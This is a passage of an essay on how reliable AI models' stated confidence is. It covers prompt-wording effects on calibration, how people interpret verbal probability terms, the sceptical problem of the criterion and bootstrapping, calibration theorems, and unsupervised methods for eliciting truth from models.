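| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability incorrect | 6.6 points | 6 |

One change of wording, which gave DeepSeek Flash no new information about any of the answers, moved its stated confidence across the 80% mark on nine of them. A user who acts only on answers above 80% would have reversed their decision on all nine, as many answers as the model got wrong in the whole test.

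One of the new wordings raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the new wordings lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. The models made too few mistakes for changes this small to show which wording is best. Most answers kept roughly the same place in the confidence ranking, so rewording harms someone who relies on a fixed threshold more than someone who checks the least confident answers first.

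Calibration also depended on when the researchers asked for the confidence. DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated when it stated its confidence along with the answer, with a calibration error of 0.029. When they asked in a separate request, its average confidence was only 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. A user who asked separately and accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have rejected many correct ones.

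Small models sometimes fail to state their confidence as a number. With one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five prompt wordings, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure for fewer than 5% of the questions on three of the tests. It often did much better with the other wordings. If researchers drop the unreadable replies and average the rest, their result describes only the cases in which the model followed the instruction.

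### How people read confidence

Models often express confidence in words, and a reader may take a word to mean a different probability than the model does. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models what probability they attach to eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the replies with the combined results of 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The average for people combines the answers of some who take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others who take it to mean nearly 50%.

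The models also gave higher probabilities than people did to both positive words such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely". If a model uses these words the same way when it answers questions, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will infer a smaller risk than the model would state as a number. The researchers asked about each word on its own, so they did not test whether models use the words this way in their answers.

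They also tested whether models use the words consistently. They had each model choose a word to fit a given number, then convert the word back to a number in a separate session. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by less than 4.5 points on average. Mistral-7B's differed by 27 points, more than the 25 it would have missed by if it had always answered 50. GPT-5.5's words therefore preserve most of the information in a number, while Mistral-7B's preserve little or none.

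People also judge an answer by features other than stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more likely to be right. The accuracy users infer can therefore differ from what the model's record supports, even if its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated.

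Such a gap can make users worse off. If a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains, acting on an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If a fluent explanation makes answers that are right 70% of the time seem 90% likely to be right, a user will act on them and lose on average.

Confidence stated as a number avoids the ambiguity of words, but people can still misread it. On the *EarthRecord* questions that required a map, Claude Opus 5.5's stated confidence averaged 63%, and 79% of its answers were correct. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 91%, and 66% of its answers were correct. A reader who relied on stated confidence would trust Gemini 3 Flash more, although it made more mistakes.

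## Whether calibration can be established without another test of truth

Researchers had to mark the answers to know that Gemini 3 Flash made more mistakes than Claude Opus 5.5. Every result about calibration or discrimination also depends on an answer key, because researchers compare a model's confidence with answers they already take to be correct. A sceptic can therefore accept all this evidence and still deny that confidence is a criterion of truth. On this view, researchers use the key to judge which answers are true, and confidence is useful only because it has agreed with the key.

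In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, measured accuracy depended on the answer key. DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% after the researchers corrected the marking and dropped one question. That question, about the disputed origin of French fries, no longer counted for or against the model's calibration. Another model first marked the biographical claims and judged that Wikipedia contradicted 20 of them, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. They checked only the trivia answers marked wrong, so if the model repeated an error in the key, its answer still counted as correct.

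### The regress of criteria

Sextus Empiricus raises this objection against every criterion in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (2.18–20). Philosophers disagree about whether there is a criterion of truth. To settle the dispute they need an agreed criterion, but they can't agree on one until the dispute is settled. Assuming a criterion gives opponents no reason to accept it, and testing it by a second criterion requires a third to test the second.

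A user of a language model can start the same regress. She trusts answers marked "95%" because of the model's record on a benchmark. She trusts the benchmark because of its answer key, the key because it came from an encyclopaedia, and the encyclopaedia because of its sources. She has to stop somewhere, and Sextus would ask what justifies stopping there.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm called this the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* explains it as two questions that each seem to need an answer to the other first: what do we know, and how do we decide in a particular case whether we know? Sceptics say we can answer neither. Methodists start with a method, such as relying on the senses, and count whatever it delivers as knowledge. Particularists start with particular things they take themselves to know and judge methods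 by those. Chisholm was a particularist, but he admits in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) that every solution is unappealing.

Calibration research is particularist. Researchers assume that people know particular answers, such as the capital of France and the product of 12 and 13, and judge a model's confidence by them. That seems the right place to start, since no general theory of knowledge is more certain than the claim that Paris is the capital of France. But a user who asks about a contested question may have no such answers to start from.

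### Certifying a source by its own reports

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented an example in 2000 to show what is wrong with letting a source establish its own reliability, which would avoid the need for a separate answer key. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) retells it. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this for ten days, she has a record of ten readings she counts as correct, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

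This is called bootstrapping. *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping* (Melchior 2020) breaks the reasoning into steps that each look harmless. Roxanne forms a belief about the fuel level from the gauge, notes the gauge's reading, combines the two, and generalises from repeated results to the conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Yet she would have reached the same conclusion if the needle had been stuck. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* sets out Stewart Cohen's version, which concerns colour vision. A card looks red, so I believe it is red, and I infer that it is the colour it looks. After enough cards I conclude that my colour vision is reliable, without ever having tested it independently.

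A user who treated a model's answers as the answer key would find the model right every time. A researcher who has a model mark its own answers comes close to doing this. If the model names the wrong winner of a boxing match, it may make the same mistake when marking and count the answer as correct.

It is no better to ask a source directly whether it is reliable. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knight would say yes, but so would a knave, and a fool would say it half the time. If the three kinds are equally common, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises only from 33% to

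1 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 40%

Asking a model whether its confidence is well calibrated is a weak test, since an overconfident model may well be overconfident about its calibration too.

Philosophers agree that Roxanne goes wrong but disagree about where. Barnett argues that her mistake comes on the first day, when she trusts a gauge she has no reason to think reliable. Others allow her to form beliefs about the fuel from the gauge, but not to use those beliefs as evidence that the gauge is reliable. Barnett replies that if Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", it would be odd for her to remain agnostic about whether the gauge is right.

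Cohen described the general problem in 2002. If a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable, then learning that it is reliable seems much too easy. If we must first know that it is reliable, Sextus's regress begins again. In either case, we can't establish that a model's stated confidence is reliable by relying on that confidence alone.

### Calibration that fails on every subject

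Even with a sound answer key, a model can be calibrated on a whole test without being calibrated on any part of it. This can happen to a model whose confidence varies and is informative, as well as to the constant predictor. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 medical questions, and in each subject states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the other half.

| Subject | Correct at 90% confidence | Correct at 60% confidence |
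|---|---|---|
| History | 50 of 50 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Medicine | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Both | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but at both confidence levels it is underconfident about history and overconfident about medicine. If a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains, acting on the medical answers given with 90% confidence only breaks even, because 80% of them are right. It would yield a clear gain if 90% were right.

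Matta and colleagues give an extreme example of this by considering only the answers a model got wrong. Accuracy in that group is zero, so any confidence above zero is too high. The example is a little unfair, because nobody can pick out the group without the answer key. The split between history and medicine is more worrying, because any user can see which subject a question belongs to. A researcher who reports only the overall result will hide the problem.

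Questions without an answer key are also a subset of the questions a model may be asked, and no benchmark can include them. A model could be perfectly calibrated on every question that anyone can mark and still be wrong to any degree about the rest.

### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain and Nature chooses the weather. The forecaster wins if the announced probabilities end up close to the observed frequencies. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can always win by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. Then it always rains after a forecast of 30% and never after one of 70%, and every forecast is wrong by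 at least 50 points.

The forecaster can stay calibrated by randomising. Suppose it tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. An adversary who controls the weather may know about the coin, but has to choose the weather before the toss, so can't arrange for rain only on the 49% days. The adversary could still send rain every day, but the forecaster would see this and raise its forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved that some procedure of this kind works against any sequence of weather, even one chosen to defeat it. Several journals rejected their paper without review on the grounds that the result could not be true (Hart 2022, *Calibrated Forecasts*).

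Hart's own short proof first supposes that the forecaster knows Nature's strategy. It could then announce each day's true probability of rain, rounded to the nearest value on a list, so it would have a good reply to every strategy Nature might use. A theorem by John von Neumann about finite two-player games then implies that one randomised strategy is good against all of Nature's strategies. Hart also calculates that N³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecast and frequency down to 1/N or less. This means 1,000 days are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points, and a million for a gap of one point.

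The Brier score shows what such a forecaster lacks. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. The table compares three forecasters there, with calibration error measured by squared gaps.

| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
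| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The second forecaster has noticed the pattern, but its forecasts are too cautious. The third has not noticed the pattern but is as well calibrated as the first and better calibrated than the second. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

Calibration is still useful to someone who has to act. Suppose Roxanne carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is 70%, because that chance of rain is high enough to make it worthwhile. If it rains on 70% of those days, no other fixed choice for them would serve her better on average. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that this holds in the long run for every decision with bounded gains and losses. But the guarantee compares her only with someone who has the same forecasts. A person who knew that it rains only on odd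 days could stay dry while carrying an umbrella half as often as someone who carried one every day.

The theorem doesn't explain good results on benchmarks. The forecaster sees each day's weather before making the next forecast, whereas a language model usually isn't told between questions whether its answers were right, so it can't adjust its confidence as it goes. But the need for feedback also supports the sceptic's case, because the ignorant forecaster's calibration comes entirely from the outcomes and so can't be achieved on questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

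### Consistency and truth

Some researchers have tried to do without the key by looking for an internal state that behaves as truth should. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", add "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the model's activations for each. They then train a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, p(Yes) and p(No), that minimise

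[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. The probe is trained without an answer key.

The method's accuracy averaged 71.2% across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the researchers gave a model called UnifiedQA a misleading prompt that began with some wrongly answered questions, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's did not fall.

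But the formula doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, since swapping p(Yes) and p(No) on every question gives an equally consistent result. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires the answer key. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true side without the key, because a conjunction is true only if both its parts are.

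Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any rule that sorts questions into two groups can satisfy the formula perfectly. One such rule is "answer yes if the question has an even number of words". "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the rule gives p(Yes) = 0 and p(No) = 1. The probabilities sum to one and one of them is zero, so the total penalty is zero, but the answer is wrong. The proof shows that consistency alone gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth. It doesn't show that a probe would find this particular rule, because the activations may not represent it in a form the probe can use.

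Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on film reviews, asking whether each review was positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, they added the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers expect more demanding consistency tests to have the same weakness, because a model that can simulate other people will also represent their beliefs, which may be consistent too.

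The best evidence on the other side comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels with the highest value of

α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones, both on common misconceptions and on school mathematics. In a task where a model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached 80% accuracy, against 60% for people. So coherence can lead to the truth when truth is the pattern that best organises the examples for the model.

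It can't show whether that condition holds. Wen and colleagues also tested the method on pairs of poems, privately counting the one that mentioned the sun as better, and it did no better than chance. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found failures on less artificial tasks. When they asked for the factual correctness of political statements, almost every method, including some trained on easy labelled examples, sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. Someone without an answer key would have received confident, well-organised labels and had no sign that anything was wrong. Consistency is still a useful negative test, because contradictory claims can't both be right, but many different sets of beliefs pass it.

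### The outside view of a record

A defender of calibration can reply that a researcher is in a better position than Arcesilaus's thinker. If the thinker doubts an impression and looks again, he only gets another impression. A researcher who doubts the date a model gives for a composer's death can consult a parish register, which exists independently of the model. Roxanne can likewise resolve her difficulty by putting a dipstick in the tank. Checking a model against an answer key isn't bootstrapping if the key comes from a source other than the model.

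A benchmark's answer key is often not fully independent of the model being tested. If the model learned a false date from the same website that the benchmark's writers consulted, its wrong answer will match the key. This is a good reason to compile keys from direct observation or from sources unlikely to be in models' training data.

Sextus could ask how the researcher knows that the register is right. The question is legitimate, but it applies equally to thermometers, court records and the reader's own memory, so it gives no special reason to distrust a model's confidence. Once a laboratory has tested a thermometer in melting ice, the thermometer is useful even though its accuracy depends on another standard, and a model's confidence can be useful in the same way. The defender does have to give up the Stoic idea of a criterion that needs no outside confirmation.

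This reply helps little when there is no register. Suppose a model states 85% confidence that eating meat is wrong. A researcher could compare such figures with a survey of philosophers, but close agreement would show that the model predicts philosophers' opinions, and philosophers disagree. The researcher could also begin, as Chisholm would, with moral claims that almost nobody doubts, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. Those claims can identify a very bad moral adviser, but they are much less useful for choosing between two decent ones who disagree about meat.

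### Reliability without proof of reliability

Reliabilists answer the sceptic differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, they hold that whether a belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. On the simplest version, the believer need not prove that the process is reliable. A child can know by sight that there is a dog in the garden without studying optics. Similarly, someone who believes a model's high-confidence answers could be justified if those answers are usually true, even if nobody has tested them.

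Roxanne seems to be a problem for this view, because a reliable gauge would give her knowledge of the fuel level and so, apparently, knowledge that the gauge is reliable. A reliabilist can answer that her procedure for testing gauges is unreliable, since it would approve a broken one. That seems right to me about her final inference, but it leaves her with no way of finding out whether the gauge works.

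Suppose a user consults two models, and one is 90% confident that an open conjecture is true while the other is 90% confident that it is false. Reliabilism implies that the user should believe whichever model is reliable about such conjectures, but it doesn't help anyone find out which one that is. Contested moral questions add another difficulty, because a process can be reliable about them only if they have true answers, and some philosophers deny that they do.

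### From checkable questions to similar ones

A more practical reply is that a good record on questions people can check supports a cautious inference to similar questions. If a model's high-confidence answers had a 1% error rate, the chance that 300 of them would all be correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Getting all 300 right is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided that the next question comes from the same source as the first 300.

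Physics explains why a thermometer tested in ice also works in a warm room, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a model's calibration will carry over to a new kind of question. GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy on trivia but was 68 points too high on school mathematics. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on an easy labelled task and used them to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B. They could tell which probe had transferred well only because they had labels for the commands.

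To test what happens when some questions have no agreed answer, Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with normative political claims, and scored each for truth by several methods. An ideal method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, so nearly all the spread in the scores would come from the mathematics. If a method were equally confident about both, half the spread would come from the mathematics. For every method that worked without labels for these examples, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the spread, even though some of these methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that combining mathematics and politics is artificial, but the result shows that a method can do well on one kind of question and still be unjustifiably confident about another.

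New research is a more promising case than ethics, because researchers can compare a new problem with older, solved ones. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled only three of the eight conjectures to which it had given an 80–89% chance of success, so a mathematician should discount its next such estimate heavily. A record of a model's confidence that conjectures are true is harder to build, because it can include only settled conjectures, which are probably easier than open ones.

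### Forecasts that resolve later

Forecasts fall between questions with an answer key and questions without one. If a model states in January that a bill has a 90% chance of becoming law by June, nobody can check the forecast at the time, but anyone can by July. The model can't have memorised the result, as GPT-5 might have when it "forecast" the 2020 election. Before relying on a new forecast, a user can check how often the model's earlier 90% forecasts came true.

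Checking calibration takes time and many forecasts. Out of 100 independent forecasts at 90%, a perfectly calibrated model would usually get between 84 and 96 right, but a model whose forecasts at that level came true only 85% of the time could easily land in the same range. Forecasts about the next decade are even harder to check, because developers will have replaced the model long before the results are in. Until then, users have to infer its accuracy about distant events from its record on near ones. This is the same inference from checkable questions to similar ones, with the same proviso.

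### A proof that needed no confidence

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an answer can be tested without already knowing the correct one. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Computers had confirmed it in trillions of cases and most mathematicians believed it, but neither counted as a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

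The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. It was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks. The checks did not use Claude's or Alpöge's confidence, so the proof would have passed even if Claude had put its chance of success at 20%, and a flawed proof would have failed even if Claude had put it at 99%.

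Sextus could still ask why anyone should trust Lean. People have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and the checking program has no relevant bug. But the statement is short compared with the proof, and programmers can write separate checkers and compare the results. The regress stops at things that people can examine without relying on the model that produced the proof.

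Where a check like this is available, confidence is mainly useful for deciding which attempts to make first. Most research has no such check. An experiment in biology, for example, can fail or mislead in ways that no program can detect from the write-up. Ethical claims are even harder to check this way. Lean could confirm that a conclusion about eating meat follows from certain premises, but people who disagree about the conclusion usually disagree about the premises too.
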